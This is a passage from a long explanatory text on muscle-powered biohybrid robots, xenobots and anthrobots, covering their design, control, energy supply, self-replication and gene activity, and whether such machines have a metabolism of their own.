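Maturing muscle pulls on its surroundings and shrinks into itself if nothing resists. The gel skeleton provides resistance only while the muscle sticks to it. In early attempts the muscle floated off within 48 hours, and on skeletons without grooves it peeled away from the ends. With grooves and the drying step, 85 per cent of the strips worked. In the simulation, a strip also moved farther with its muscle fully attached (2.44 mm) than with the middle half of the muscle loose (1.70 mm).

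To make the strip jump, the team put it in a bath between two electrodes and applied a pulse. The muscle contracted, curling the strip and pushing it 5.1 mm off the bottom, a third of the strip's length. The muscle then relaxed, the gel sprang back, and the strip sank.

Balciunaite and colleagues used the same design to make a swimmer and a gripper. The swimmer was a more buoyant strip. At one or two pulses a second it rose and then sank, but at three it reached the surface and stayed there. The gripper was a strip fixed to a holder. It closed around an object 3.3 mm across, dragged it 1.8 cm, and let go when the current stopped.

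The best strips moved up to eleven times as far as earlier devices with a similar amount of muscle. But of five strips built to the same design, the weakest moved 0.5 mm and the strongest 6.6 mm. Each strip was consistent from one contraction to the next, so the differences between strips must have arisen while the muscle was growing.

### Muscle that beats and muscle that waits

Heart muscle cells beat on their own and pass their electrical rhythm to their neighbours, so a whole sheet contracts almost at once. Skeletal muscle contracts only when it receives a nerve signal, so a body can use a few fibres for a gentle pull and many for a strong one, or switch the muscle off. Raman explains that heart muscle has been popular for swimming robots because swimming is often rhythmic, while most walking robots use skeletal muscle.

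The best-known early swimmer was an artificial stingray built in 2016 from rat heart cells, with a gold skeleton. The cells twitched in response to light, and faster flashes made the fins flap faster. To turn the ray, its makers flashed the light faster on one side than on the other. IEEE Spectrum's *a cyborg stingray made of rat muscles and gold* describes how they led it through an obstacle course 250 mm long. It swam at 3.2 mm a second, according to a review by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Construction and control of bio-syncretic robots actuated by living materials*.

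In 2022 a Harvard team led by Kit Parker made a robotic fish that could swim without flashes. Axios' *A robotic "fish" powered by human heart cells* (2022) reported that the fish had a body of paper, plastic and gelatin, with sheets of human heart cells on both sides of its tail. When the muscle on one side contracted, it stretched the muscle on the other, and the stretch triggered the next beat. The fish reached 15 mm, or about one body length, a second. Li and colleagues report that its muscle kept beating for up to 108 days, or 38 million beats, at least 16 times as long as in earlier fish of this kind.

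Because heart muscle beats without a signal, engineers find it hard to control exactly when it contracts and how strongly. Skeletal muscle is easier to control. In 2018 Yuya Morimoto and colleagues in Tokyo attached two skeletal muscles to opposite sides of a joint, so that each could pull against the other, as the biceps and triceps do in an arm. They mixed myoblasts into sheets of gel, fixed the resulting muscles to a plastic base and stimulated them through gold electrodes, according to *Nanomaterial-based biohybrid hydrogel in bioelectronics*. The robot could pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. Balciunaite and colleagues report that the skeletal muscles in robots of this type are 5 to 16 mm long and 0.1 to 0.5 mm thick.

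In 2024, a Japanese team that included Morimoto followed this with a robot that walked on two legs. They made it walk, turn and stop by applying electricity to the muscle, according to Scimex's *Small steps from a robot with muscles is a giant leap*.

The two kinds of muscle differ less in a dish than in a body, because lab-grown skeletal muscle sometimes twitches without a signal. One of the ETH Zurich strips walked best this way. It twitched about three times a second and moved 6.2 mm a second, or about 25 body lengths a minute. Balciunaite and colleagues rank it as faster for its size than every earlier biohybrid robot. That can be true only of walkers, since the heart-cell fish swam about 60 body lengths a minute.

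When the walking strip reached a corner, it slowed down and took about ten seconds to get round. The muscle kept twitching at the same rate throughout, and nobody was steering. If the strip missed the gap, it bounced off the pillar beside it. The shape of the obstacle and the push of the muscle are enough to explain its path, though the slowing might have looked like caution to an onlooker.

### Triggering muscle with electricity and light

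Most engineers trigger skeletal muscle with electrodes in the surrounding liquid. The method is simple, but the electric field is uneven and hard to confine to one muscle, according to *Skeletal Muscle Tissue Engineering*.

Light is easier to aim. Engineers give the cells a gene for a light-sensitive channel, a protein that forms a gate in the cell membrane. A flash opens the gate, and charged particles flow into the cell. This causes the kind of electrical change that a nerve would normally cause, and the muscle then contracts as usual. But the cells must be genetically modified, and light does not travel far through tissue.

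Poor penetration matters little when the muscle is only one layer of cells thick, as it is in MIT's swimming strip. Raman's group had grown such a layer in 2025, on a disc modelled on the eye's iris, but it moved only about a tenth of a millimetre. The gel beneath it, fibrin, was so soft that the muscle could make it shrivel. For the swimmer, the group tried a different gel, varying its stiffness and the shape of its grooves. Muscle cells lined up better in square grooves than in curved ones, and they pulled hardest on the stiffer gels, according to Chu. A film half a millimetre thick gave the cells enough support but was light enough for them to stay attached when they contracted.

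Bawa, Berman and colleagues reported in *2D Skeletal Muscle Thin Film Actuators Enhance Efficiency of Biohybrid Robots* that the new film produced ten times the force of earlier single-layer skeletal muscle. It also produced 20 times the force of the same volume of thick, three-dimensional tissue. Earlier films had worked for less than ten minutes when not tied down, while the new ones worked for more than 30 days. The swimmer could turn 1,200 degrees a minute, a little over three full circles.

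In all these robots, a person directs the movement that the muscle produces. *Controllable self propulsion of a biohybrid millirobot* (2026) describes another example, a robot that moves by muscle while its operators steer it with a magnetic field. Engineers have also put some of the control equipment on the robot itself. Li and colleagues describe a walker from 2023 that carried tiny lights to trigger its muscle. The lights drew power from a nearby radio antenna, so the robot had no wires, but the commands still came from outside.

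Engineers at Northwestern University went further by using one kind of fibre both to stimulate muscle and to measure its response. Their robot, nearly the size of a sugar cube, has two bundles of lab-grown muscle side by side. The fibres are made of soft, conductive plastic and touch the muscle directly, so they can make it contract with as little as one volt, using about 0.38 milliwatts. The engineers can stimulate each bundle separately, and the robot walks at 5.4 mm a minute, according to *Biohybrid Robots with Embedded Conductive Fibers for Actuation, Sensing, and Closed-loop Control*.

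The fibres can act as sensors because their electrical resistance changes when they stretch. If *R* is the resistance of a fibre at rest, Δ*R* the change in resistance, and ε the stretch as a fraction of the fibre's length, then the sensitivity, or gauge factor, is

*G* = (Δ*R*/*R*)/ε

For these fibres *G* is about 155, so a stretch of only 0.1 per cent changes the resistance by about 15 per cent. The fibres can therefore measure muscle movements to within hundredths of a millimetre. However, they work only over a narrow range of stretch. Xie, Surendran and colleagues found that an earlier version, 0.05 to 0.1 mm thick, stayed elastic only up to a stretch of 0.5 per cent.

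The Northwestern team connected the sensors to a controller that adjusts the stimulation according to how the muscle is contracting. In continuous operation, the muscle tired significantly less with this feedback than without it (*p* = 0.038). If feedback made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in a hundred, so the evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming.

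Among the 2026 robots, the Northwestern walker comes closest to having interoception, because a measurement of its muscle's movement changes what the muscle does next. However, the robot does not measure whether the muscle cells have enough sugar or oxygen. Artificial parts do all the sensing and adjusting, so the muscle would contract in the same way if a person read the fibres and turned a dial.

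### Food, oxygen and warmth

Most muscle-driven robots have to stay in a liquid that supplies what blood would in an animal. The heart-cell stingray, for instance, swam in Tyrode's solution, which contains salts and the sugar its muscle burned. Someone has to prepare the liquid, control its acidity and oxygen, and keep it at about 37°C if the cells come from a mammal, as Raman notes.

Bacteria also thrive in warm, sugary liquid, and lab-grown muscle has no immune system to fight them. Balciunaite and colleagues therefore added antibiotics to the liquid. They also replaced half of it every day to supply fresh nutrients and remove waste such as lactic acid.

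Oxygen sets a limit on how thick the muscle can grow. In an animal, almost every muscle fibre lies next to a tiny blood vessel. Most lab-grown muscle has no blood vessels, so oxygen has to seep in from the surface, and cells on the way use it up. Suppose that oxygen enters from one side only, and that the tissue uses it at a steady rate *R* per unit of volume. If the concentration at the surface is *C*, and *D* measures how readily oxygen spreads through the tissue, it reaches a depth of

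*d* = √(2*DC*/*R*)

Cells deeper than *d* get no oxygen. Because of the square root, doubling *d* takes four times as much oxygen at the surface. Hard work reduces *d*, since active muscle has a higher *R*.

In practice the limit is about 0.1 mm, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper. Balciunaite and colleagues saw its effect when they cut through their strips and stained the tissue. The muscle layer was 0.3 mm thick, but the cells had gathered in the top 0.1 mm. Making a layer thicker may therefore add bulk without much strength.

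Engineers get round this in several ways. Some keep the muscle thin, as in the MIT swimmer. Others join several small muscles, as the ETH Zurich team did when they glued two strips end to end and got a larger movement. Some groups build channels through the tissue and pump liquid along them. Another method is to mix living algae into the muscle, where they make oxygen. *Microalgae empower skeletal muscle via increased force production and viability* reports that muscle with live algae pulled harder in the light. Muscle with dead algae showed no such gain, which suggests that photosynthesis was responsible.

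Insect muscle needs much less care than mammalian muscle. Li and colleagues report that it can contract at 5 to 35°C, and that in one experiment it survived for more than 90 days without a change of liquid. One device that used it worked in open air for over five days. Muscle-driven robots therefore need constant care partly because engineers choose mammalian cells, which many of them use because they trained in medical research.

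Mammalian muscle can last for months with enough care. Li and colleagues list a gripping or lifting device from 2025, driven by skeletal muscle, that lasted 178 days. Muscle taken directly from an animal doesn't last as long. In August 2026, researchers at the Shenyang Institute of Automation in China described a robotic manta ray that used a muscle from a bullfrog's leg. The muscle responded to electricity for up to 11 days but drove the robot reliably for only seven, according to New Atlas' *Frog muscle put to use in swimming robotic manta ray*.

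These lifetimes are not directly comparable, because some measure how long the muscle could still twitch and others how long it could do useful work. People fed the muscle throughout, so none of the lifetimes shows how long a robot can maintain itself.

### Training muscle and helping it heal

The bullfrog muscle's one great advantage was its strength. It pulled with a steady force of 6.5 newtons, enough to hold up about 650 grams. Lab-grown muscles are far weaker. Li and colleagues list one from 2025 that produced 0.0029 newtons.

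In December 2026 Shota Noda and colleagues at the University of Tokyo reported a way to strengthen muscle grown from C2C12 mouse cells, the same cells the ETH Zurich team used. These cells are easy to grow in large numbers but usually form weak muscle. The researchers tested combinations of substances that might help the cells mature. The idea came from their earlier work on growing muscle together with nerve cells. The best mixture increased the force of contraction 15.6-fold, according to the University of Tokyo's *Muscle-boosting mixology beefs up biohybrid robot strength*. The treated muscle had better-organised contracting filaments, and genes involved in contraction were more active.

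The Tokyo team then stacked several of these muscles, each 30 to 40 mm long, in a frame. Electric pulses made the stack lift a 5-gram coin 20 times. The bullfrog muscle could have held up more than a hundred such coins, which weigh about 0.05 newtons each. But the approach seems to scale well, because force grew almost in proportion to the number of muscles in tests with up to 30. The team has not yet worked out how to get enough oxygen and nutrients to all the muscles in a large stack.

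Exercise also strengthens lab-grown muscle. Raman's group found that repeated flashes of light made muscle pull harder and walking robots move faster, and they trained the muscle on the MIT swimmer the same way. Muscle can even train itself. At the National University of Singapore, Pengyu Chen and colleagues linked two rings of muscle so that each pulled against the other whenever it twitched. They then built a robot from one trained ring and two flexible tails that swam three times as fast as versions with ordinary muscle, according to NUS (2026).

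The trained robot swam at 467 mm a minute, which AlphaGalileo's *What a flex* (2026) presents as the fastest speed for any such robot so far. The heart-cell fish was nearly twice as fast, at 900 mm a minute, so the record presumably applies only to robots that use skeletal muscle. More importantly, the muscle became stronger without anyone stimulating it. *Modular Assembly of Biohybrid Machines Using Force-Enhanced Skeletal Muscle Actuators* describes a similar effect with a single muscle on a springy frame. The muscle exercised itself by pulling against the frame with each twitch.

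Unlike an electric motor, muscle gets stronger with use and can heal. In an animal, skeletal muscle contains stem cells that stay inactive until an injury, when they produce new fibres. Raman's group used this ability to repair damaged muscle in robots. New fibres grew, and the muscle regained all the force it had before the injury. Exercising the new fibres with light sped up recovery.

Heart muscle lacks this ability, so the fish could not have replaced damaged muscle in the same way. The non-muscle parts of a robot lack it too. Balciunaite and colleagues examined their gel skeletons under a microscope and found no cells inside. If the gel tears, the muscle next to it may heal, but the gel has no cells to close the tear.

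### What happens when the muscle fails

Muscle can fail temporarily from fatigue, or permanently when its cells die or it detaches from the skeleton. According to Li and colleagues, skeletal muscle tires mainly because long stimulation upsets the energy supply inside its cells and disrupts the steps that turn an electrical signal into a contraction. Heart muscle also tires, and if it has to beat too fast for too long, calcium can build up in its cells and damage them.

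Only the Northwestern walker can respond to fatigue, because its controller can change the stimulation as the contractions change. If the muscle died, the controller could keep sending pulses, but the sensing fibres would detect no movement and the robot would stand still.

The other robots stop doing whatever the muscle made them do. ETH Zurich's jumping and swimming strips are denser than the liquid, so they come to rest on the bottom of the dish. The gripper opens and drops what it is holding. In Tokyo's lifting device, the coin goes back down. The heart-cell ray and fish stop swimming, and the bullfrog-powered manta ray needs another frog's muscle after about a week.

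A robot with two muscles can lose half of its abilities when one fails. If one fin of the MIT swimmer stopped working, the other could still flap, but the operator could no longer balance the two to swim straight. In Morimoto's robot, the surviving muscle could pull the joint one way, but there would be no opposing muscle to pull it back. The two-legged walker could at best pivot on its failed leg.

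Dead muscle soon starts to break down, but the rest of the robot does not. The fish's plastic fins and the MIT swimmer's gel film keep their shape without sugar or oxygen.

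## How organisms built from frog cells work

A xenobot is made entirely of cells, with no plastic fins or gel film that could outlast them. When its stored energy runs out, the whole body sheds cells and deteriorates. The cells also build much of the body themselves. For the first xenobots, a computer chose the shape and a biologist carved it, but the cells stuck together, turned into skin and started to beat on their own.

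### Designing a walking xenobot

In 2020 Kriegman and colleagues set out to make a lump of frog tissue that could travel along the bottom of a dish. They modeled the tissue on a computer as small cubes, with passive cubes for skin and contractile cubes, which swelled and shrank twice a second, for heart muscle. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for arrangements that travelled well, much as one later did for the ETH Zurich muscle strips.

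The algorithm began with random bodies. A physics simulation let each body move for ten seconds and scored it by its final distance from where it started. Altered copies of the high scorers then replaced the low scorers. To get a variety of designs, the team ran the search 100 times from different random starts and took the best body from each run.

The team first simulated the bodies on dry land and let the algorithm fine-tune the timing of the contractions. The resulting designs were useless because they bounded along, with no part touching the ground for an average of 47 per cent of each stride. Real xenobots of this kind sink in water and never leave the floor of the dish. The team therefore simulated the bodies under water, with buoyancy and drag, and gave each contractile cube a random delay. A body could then do well only if its shape turned badly coordinated twitches into movement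 in one direction. The new designs touched the ground 93.3 per cent of the time.

The team then filtered the designs in two steps. First, they scrambled the timing of the contractions again and ranked the designs by how well they kept moving. Then they removed designs that were impractical to build or develop further. Frog tissue tends to close small gaps as it grows, so any notch had to be at least 0.1 mm wide, about 12 per cent of the body's length. The team also rejected any body that was more than half muscle, because muscle uses far more energy than skin and they wanted to leave room in later versions for other tissues, such as sensory cells.

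Blackiston, of Tufts University, built the surviving designs by hand. His main material was the animal cap, a patch at the top of an early frog embryo that normally becomes skin and nervous tissue. He placed tissue that was about to become heart between two animal caps, and within an hour the three layers healed together. He then carved the lump into shape with fine forceps and a hot wire 0.013 mm thick.

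Frog skin normally grows cilia, so the team injected the embryos with a genetic message that stops cilia from forming. This ensured that only the muscle could move the body. Sam Kriegman, who worked on the computer designs, told EMBS, the IEEE's biomedical engineering society, that these xenobots moved on twitching "legs" as the heart tissue pulsed and pushed off the floor.

The team built six copies of one design and made 27 ten-minute recordings of them. The xenobots moved in the direction the simulation had predicted more often than chance would explain (*p* < 0.01). When the team turned them upside down, they covered much less ground, as the simulation had also predicted. This was a good control because an upside-down xenobot has the same cells and the same amount of muscle, and differs only in how its shape meets the floor.

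Other designs worked only in simulation. Some had a hole through the middle, which reduced drag. In a later round, the algorithm turned the hole into a pouch for carrying things. Blackiston built a body with a hole, but it had no muscle and carried nothing.

### What the cells do unprompted

The algorithm determined the body's outline and where the muscle went. It did not specify how cells stick together, which kinds of skin cell they become or how heart cells keep time. The cells already do these things in a frog. When frog stem cells from the inner layer of an animal cap are shaken apart and put back in a dish, they gather into a ball within a day. Without further treatment, they become the various cells of frog skin, including cells that secrete mucus and cells that move salts across the surface.

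Kriegman and colleagues had modelled the heart cells' timing as random noise, but the real cells synchronized, and their joint contractions helped the body move. The finished xenobots also kept the shape Blackiston had carved, and they closed cuts in their surface. Kriegman and colleagues point out that a machine made of artificial materials would not do this unless somebody had designed it to.

In one sense nobody designed the abilities of a xenobot's cells. The cells have the same abilities in ordinary frogs and tadpoles, where heart cells synchronise and skin closes over wounds. A xenobot puts them in a new arrangement.

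### Swimming xenobots

In the next version, the team mostly did without muscle and sculpting. Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues (2021), in *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, let animal caps develop into swimmers. The researchers cut the cap from a day-old embryo and put it in mild salt water at 14°C, where it heals into a ball within about an hour. The outer cells grow cilia over the next few days, and the ball starts to swim after about four days.

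Kriegman writes in *Biological Robots* that the ball of frog cells typically follows a corkscrew path, at the same speed as an early tadpole gliding on its own cilia. The matching speed is unsurprising, since the ball and the tadpole have the same skin.

Some developmental biologists complained that the team had merely given an old preparation a new name. They had been cutting out animal caps for decades and knew that the pieces moved. Blackiston largely agrees, saying in his part of *Biological Robots* that the simplest swimmers are animal caps and that their movement was no discovery. He avoids the word "xenobot" and doesn't think his creations are organisms by any definition, whereas his colleague Michael Levin calls them proto-organisms. Blackiston does claim that using these tissues as building materials is new, with muscle or cilia placed where a designer wants them.

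Blackiston also says that the muscle and cilia "behave like windup toys". Onlookers often see more than that when a xenobot suddenly turns round, or returns to an object repeatedly as if examining it. According to Kriegman, simulated bundles of motors with no senses do the same when something tips them into a new position. The xenobots described up to 2023 had no known mechanism for linking sensing to movement across the whole body. Individual cells could sense things and signal to their neighbours, but the body did not use this information to steer.

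In one experiment, Blackiston and colleagues gave the swimmers a simple kind of memory by adding a photoconvertible protein, which glows in a different colour after exposure to light of a particular wavelength. The experimenters could later check the colour to see whether a xenobot had met that light. For the memory to guide the xenobot's behaviour, some further mechanism would have to respond to the altered protein.

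The xenobots healed after the team cut them halfway open with a scalpel, though they had no added parts to help them do so. Kriegman thinks the wounds could have closed simply because sticky particles cling to one another. If he is right, the healing may be weaker evidence that a xenobot acts to protect itself than it first appears, since two drops of water also merge into a round one. But stickiness alone would not explain how the cells survived the cut.

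### Piles that become new xenobots

A xenobot moving through a dish of small particles pushes some of them along, and over 24 hours a group of xenobots will gather debris into heaps. Nobody had selected the designs for this behavior. Simulated xenobots also heap up particles, although the simulation contains only moving bodies and objects they can bump into.

In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues replaced the debris with loose frog stem cells. They scattered about 60,000 cells in a dish 6 cm wide, put 12 spherical xenobots of about 3,000 cells each in the middle, and left them overnight. The xenobots pushed some of the loose cells into piles, where the cells stuck together. Over five days, piles of about 50 or more cells could become balls of skin with cilia and swim away. When the team left loose cells in a dish without xenobots,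 no new xenobots formed.

These xenobots reproduce by assembling copies of themselves from parts lying around them, which engineers call kinematic self-replication. Animals and plants instead grow and then split, bud or give birth. Biologists had previously seen kinematic self-replication among molecules, but never among whole cells or organisms.

The spherical xenobots produced only one generation of offspring in four of five trials, and two in the fifth. The offspring were smaller and fewer with each generation, until the piles of cells were too small to become swimmers.

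To keep replication going longer, the team used another evolutionary algorithm. It started with 16 random body shapes, placed nine copies of each in a simulated dish with loose cells, and counted how many generations followed. The best shape that Blackiston could build was a thick C. Loose cells got caught in its opening, and the xenobot pushed them along until they formed a large pile.

Twelve real C-shaped xenobots produced two, three and four generations in three trials, an average of three, compared with 1.2 for the spheres. The two-generation trial ended because of a fungal infection, so the average might otherwise have been higher. In Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*, Kriegman says the most successful group's descendants reached "great-great-grandchildren". There were only eight trials in all, so the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

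Even C-shaped parents produced spherical offspring, because loose cells form a ball when they stick together, whereas a person has to carve the C with a hot wire. The C shape helped only by making the first generation of offspring larger, which let them build larger piles of cells. Across the eight trials, the size of the first generation correlated closely with the number of generations that followed (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match). Tripling the density of cells available to spherical parents, from 50 to 150 per square millimetre, hardly increased the size of their offspring.

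The organisms pushed the loose cells together, but the experimenters had to do nearly everything else. For each pool of loose cells, they cut the caps from 30 embryos, discarded the outer layer and shook the rest apart in a special liquid. They kept the dishes still and switched off the microscope lamps, because heat from the lamps stirred the water. After 20 hours they moved the offspring to a clean dish, washed away leftover cells and waited five or six days for the young to mature. Then they put the 12 largest among fresh cells.

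Blackiston calls xenobot replication "a fragile process requiring careful titration". A frog makes its eggs from food it has eaten, but the parent xenobots did not make or feed the cells that became their offspring. The offspring also did not help keep the parents alive, so replication is poor evidence that a xenobot is working to preserve itself.

The team also simulated a possible use, in which C-shaped xenobots swam among loose wires, tiny batteries and lights. They sometimes switched on a light by knocking a wire into place, and they also pushed stem cells together into new xenobots. As the swarm spread to more dishes, the total number of lights it had switched on rose with the square of time. The model depended on an ever-growing supply of stem cells. Kriegman and colleagues say frogs can provide them, since one female can lay thousands of eggs a day and frogs themselves reproduce.

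### A fixed store of energy

In a normal embryo, the yolk nourishes the cells until the tadpole can eat. A ball of skin never grows a mouth or gut, so it cannot replace the yolk it uses up. The spherical swimmers therefore last 10 to 14 days. The earlier walking xenobots also moved for days or weeks without nutrients.

A xenobot's lifespan thus depends on its budget. If it starts with an amount *E* of usable energy and spends it at an average rate *P*, it can last for at most

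*T* = *E*/*P*

Adding muscle raises *P* and shortens *T*, which is one reason Kriegman and colleagues limited muscle to half the body. The real lifespan may be shorter than *T*, because an infection or the failure of a vital part can kill cells that still have yolk.

Replication does not remove the limit for any individual. The loose cells bring their own yolk, so a new generation starts with a fresh store, but the parents continue to use up theirs. The makers see the limit as an advantage because a xenobot that escaped, or that had finished a job inside a patient's body, would stop by itself unless someone had engineered its metabolism to keep it going.

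The xenobots lived without food, but the team still cared for them by changing the water three times a week, keeping them cool and adding an antibiotic. Even so, a xenobot needs much less from people than a strip of mouse muscle does.

### Gene activity and a response to sound

In *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested whether cells taken out of an embryo carry on as they would have inside it. They compared gene activity in week-old spherical xenobots and embryos of the same age by counting transcripts, the working copies of genes that a cell makes when it uses them. Xenobots live in saltier water than embryos usually do, so the team first raised some embryos in the saltier water. Only six of about 24,500 transcripts changed substantially, so salt could not explain much of any difference between xenobots and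 embryos.

The difference between xenobots and embryos was far larger. Out of 28,009 transcripts, 1,962 were much more abundant in xenobots and 5,053 were much less abundant. Most of these differences could have arisen without any cell changing its behaviour. A xenobot is a ball of skin, so it lacks the transcripts that come with an embryo's muscles, gut and brain. The team therefore ignored the 5,053 less abundant transcripts. Some of the increases were just as misleading, because the tissue that makes skin is only about a tenth of an embryo but the whole of a xenobot.

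The team removed every gene that a published catalogue listed for frog skin cells, along with duplicates and genes of unknown function. They matched the rest to human genes and were left with 537 that were more active in xenobots for some reason other than the abundance of skin. The catalogue came from younger embryos, so it may have missed genes that skin cells normally switch on later. The true number may therefore be lower than 537, although the strict filtering probably also removed some genuine changes.

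The 537 genes included ones involved in movement, metabolism, immune defence and stress response. Many were evolutionarily ancient, shared by humans, frogs and their very distant relatives. Some belonged to a group of genes that become more active in human bodies after death. Pai and colleagues find this suggestive because the embryo that supplied the cells no longer exists, though its cells live on. Stress might be a simpler explanation, since cells in a corpse and cells cut from an embryo have both lost the signals they normally receive from the rest of the body.

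For 96 per cent of the genes that the team compared, activity also varied more between xenobots than between embryos. Pai and colleagues suggest that the cells were trying out different patterns of gene activity in a situation for which evolution had not prepared them. Earlier research found that cells under unfamiliar stress can change their gene activity at random until something relieves the stress. If xenobot cells do this, they are adjusting to their new circumstances, which a wind-up toy does not do.

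However, the evidence for greater variation is indirect. The team estimated how much individuals differed from three samples of 50 xenobots each and three samples of ten embryos each, rather than measuring xenobots singly. Combining 50 bodies hides more variation than combining ten, so the comparison depends on correcting properly for sample size. Greater variation could also mean only that cells without their usual signals are less well regulated.

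The more active genes included some that animals use to sense sound and touch, so the team exposed xenobots to sound vibrations. The xenobots changed how they moved, while embryos of the same age did not. This result qualifies Kriegman's description of bodies that swim without regard to their surroundings, but it doesn't establish that the xenobot as a whole senses anything. If each cell with cilia reacts to vibration on its own, the ball will swim differently without any information passing between its parts.

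### Anthrobots

Anthrobots show that xenobots did not depend on something peculiar to frogs or embryos, such as the frog embryo's well-known ability to rearrange itself. In *Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) describe making these small swimming bodies from cells that line the human windpipe and lungs. The donors were adults, some of them elderly.

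In the airway, cilia sweep mucus along. When single airway cells grow in a gel, they multiply into hollow balls with the cilia on the inside, where they cannot move the ball. Gumuskaya and colleagues grew such balls for two weeks, dissolved the gel and moved the balls into liquid in non-stick dishes. Over the next week the balls turned inside out, and many began to swim. Because no one has to carve them, a laboratory can grow large numbers at once. "Unlike Xenobots, they don't require tweezers or scalpels", according to the Wyss Institute's *Scientists build tiny biological robots from human cells*.

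Anthrobots measure between 0.03 and 0.5 mm across, whereas spherical xenobots average about 0.5 to 0.6 mm. They swim at 0.005 to 0.05 mm a second, so a fast one crosses 3 mm in a minute. About half of the 2,281 balls of cells that the team followed for three weeks never moved, although most of these had cilia. A drug that stops cilia from beating drastically reduced the movement of the others.

The team filmed about 200 moving anthrobots for five hours and divided the film into 30-second pieces. Most anthrobots kept to one style of movement. One swimming in circles had a 92 per cent chance of still doing so in the next half-minute, and one swimming straight had an 80 per cent chance of continuing. Xenobots were similar, at 95 and 67 per cent.

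A separate analysis of about 350 anthrobots linked these styles of movement to how their cilia were arranged. Small, smooth balls with cilia all over stayed put or wriggled, probably because the cilia on opposite sides pushed against each other. Larger, less regular bodies with cilia all over tended to swim straight, and bodies with cilia bunched on one side tended to circle.

In a second study, *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025) watched 28 anthrobots develop in the gel. Sixteen hardly grew. Of the 12 that did, only three came from a single cell, and nine formed when separate growing balls collided and merged. This complicates the first study's account, in which every anthrobot began as one cell. An anthrobot often has several founding cells, rather like a xenobot made from a pile of cells.

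The 2025 study found that gene activity changed more in anthrobots than in xenobots. Of 22,518 transcripts, 8,992 differed significantly between newly formed anthrobots and the airway cells they had grown from. Missing organs could not account for the difference, because the study compared anthrobots with their own source cells, although any airway cell changes the activity of many genes as it matures and grows cilia. Some of the newly active genes normally help lay out the body of an embryo, including genes that distinguish front from back. About 13 per cent of the genes that became more active are also active in a human embryo a few days old, when it is a solid ball of cells.

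Anthrobots also looked younger than the cells they came from on an epigenetic clock, a test that estimates age from chemical marks on DNA. The clock is a statistical tool developed on ordinary tissue, so a lower reading doesn't necessarily mean the cells will live longer. Like xenobots, anthrobots can heal after mechanical damage.

Xenobots and anthrobots differ most in how they get their energy. Anthrobots are made from adult airway cells, which contain no yolk, so people have to feed them by replacing the liquid around them every few days. When fed, they outlive unfed xenobots. The 2023 study gives their lifespan as 45 to 60 days in one place and four to six weeks in another, after which they break down into debris. Neither figure measures how long an anthrobot could last on its own reserves.

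The anthrobots' most surprising effect was on damaged nerve tissue. Gumuskaya and colleagues grew a flat layer of human nerve cells in a dish and scraped a gap through it. Single anthrobots could travel along the gap, and those that turned more or swam faster touched more of its edges. The team then let several anthrobots fuse into a larger clump and laid it across the gap.

In five of ten trials, the bridge stayed attached to both sides of the gap for three days. In all five, nerve cells grew underneath it and joined the two sides. The new tissue was about as dense as the undamaged layer, while the rest of the gap stayed mostly empty. To test whether weight alone was responsible, the team laid agarose, a jelly made from seaweed, on other gaps for four days, and nothing grew.

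The agarose test rules out simple pressure as the cause, but agarose differs from an anthrobot in many ways. It is not alive, releases no proteins and has no cells for a nerve fibre to grip. Gumuskaya and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which property of the anthrobots is responsible. Another control could use a clump of the same airway cells without working cilia. If nerve cells grew under that too, the repair would not depend on the anthrobots' ability to move, and might be an effect that living airway tissue has on any nerve cells it touches.

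## Whether a muscle-driven robot has a metabolism of its own

In a muscle-driven robot, the muscle cells meet nearly all of the five metabolic conditions, but the robot as a whole meets almost none. Similarly, when a horse pulls a cart, the metabolism belongs to the horse. Feeding the horse does not repair the cart, and nobody attributes hunger to the cart. The distinction between part and whole is less obvious in the robot because engineers grow the muscle onto it and can't detach it after use.

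### Scoring the cells and the robot

| Condition | Muscle cells | Whole robot |
|---|---|---|
| Material turnover | Yes | Only in the muscle |
| Closure | Yes | No |
| Precariousness | Yes | No |
| Adaptivity | Yes | No, except perhaps in the Northwestern walker |
| Interoception | Within each cell, at most | No, except perhaps in the Northwestern walker |

Muscle cells constantly break down their own proteins and make new ones from nutrients in the liquid around them. Their genes, enzymes and membranes maintain one another, and if this chemistry stops, the cells soon die. They also respond to trouble before it kills them. When a muscle cell runs short of ATP, an enzyme called AMPK makes it take in more sugar and cut back on processes that use a lot of energy, such as building protein. Over longer periods, muscle in robots changes its form and strength in response to exercise and injury,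 as *Biohybrid Tendons Enhance the Power‐to‐Weight Ratio and Modularity of Muscle‐Powered Robots* notes.

AMPK affects the whole cell, so one could call it interoception on a very small scale. But lab-grown muscle usually has no nerves, and a fibre running out of sugar sends no signal that would make the robot rest or look for food.

In a muscle-driven robot, only the muscle replaces its material. The MIT swimmer's gel film and the artificial stingray's gold skeleton keep the material they started with.

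The robot lacks closure because the dependence between its parts goes only one way. The muscle in the ETH Zurich strips depends on its gel skeleton but does nothing to build or mend it. The dependence is mutual in an animal, where bones anchor muscles and the pull of muscles keeps bones strong, which is why astronauts lose bone in orbit. The robot's muscle also doesn't build the electrodes that trigger it, or make or fetch its own food.

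An experimenter can check for precariousness by switching the robot off and seeing whether the muscle survives. If no light flashes on the MIT swimmer, its fins stop, but the muscle stays alive as long as a technician keeps changing the liquid. The muscle may weaken from lack of exercise, but its survival depends on the chemistry inside its cells and on the technician's work, and the robot's activity contributes to neither. A tuna, by contrast, has to keep swimming to push water through its gills, and it suffocates if it stops.

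The same muscle cells in a plain dish would get the same scores as the cells in the table. Building them into a robot gives them something to move but meets no further condition. Someone who thinks, like Jonas, that every cell has a faint inner life already has reason to believe this of muscle cells in a dish.

### Nasuto and Bishop on borrowed tissue

In *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, Slawomir Nasuto and J. Mark Bishop give the most direct argument against the idea that such machines have anything at stake. They start with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and answers Chinese notes by following an English rule-book, so well that the people outside think he understands Chinese.

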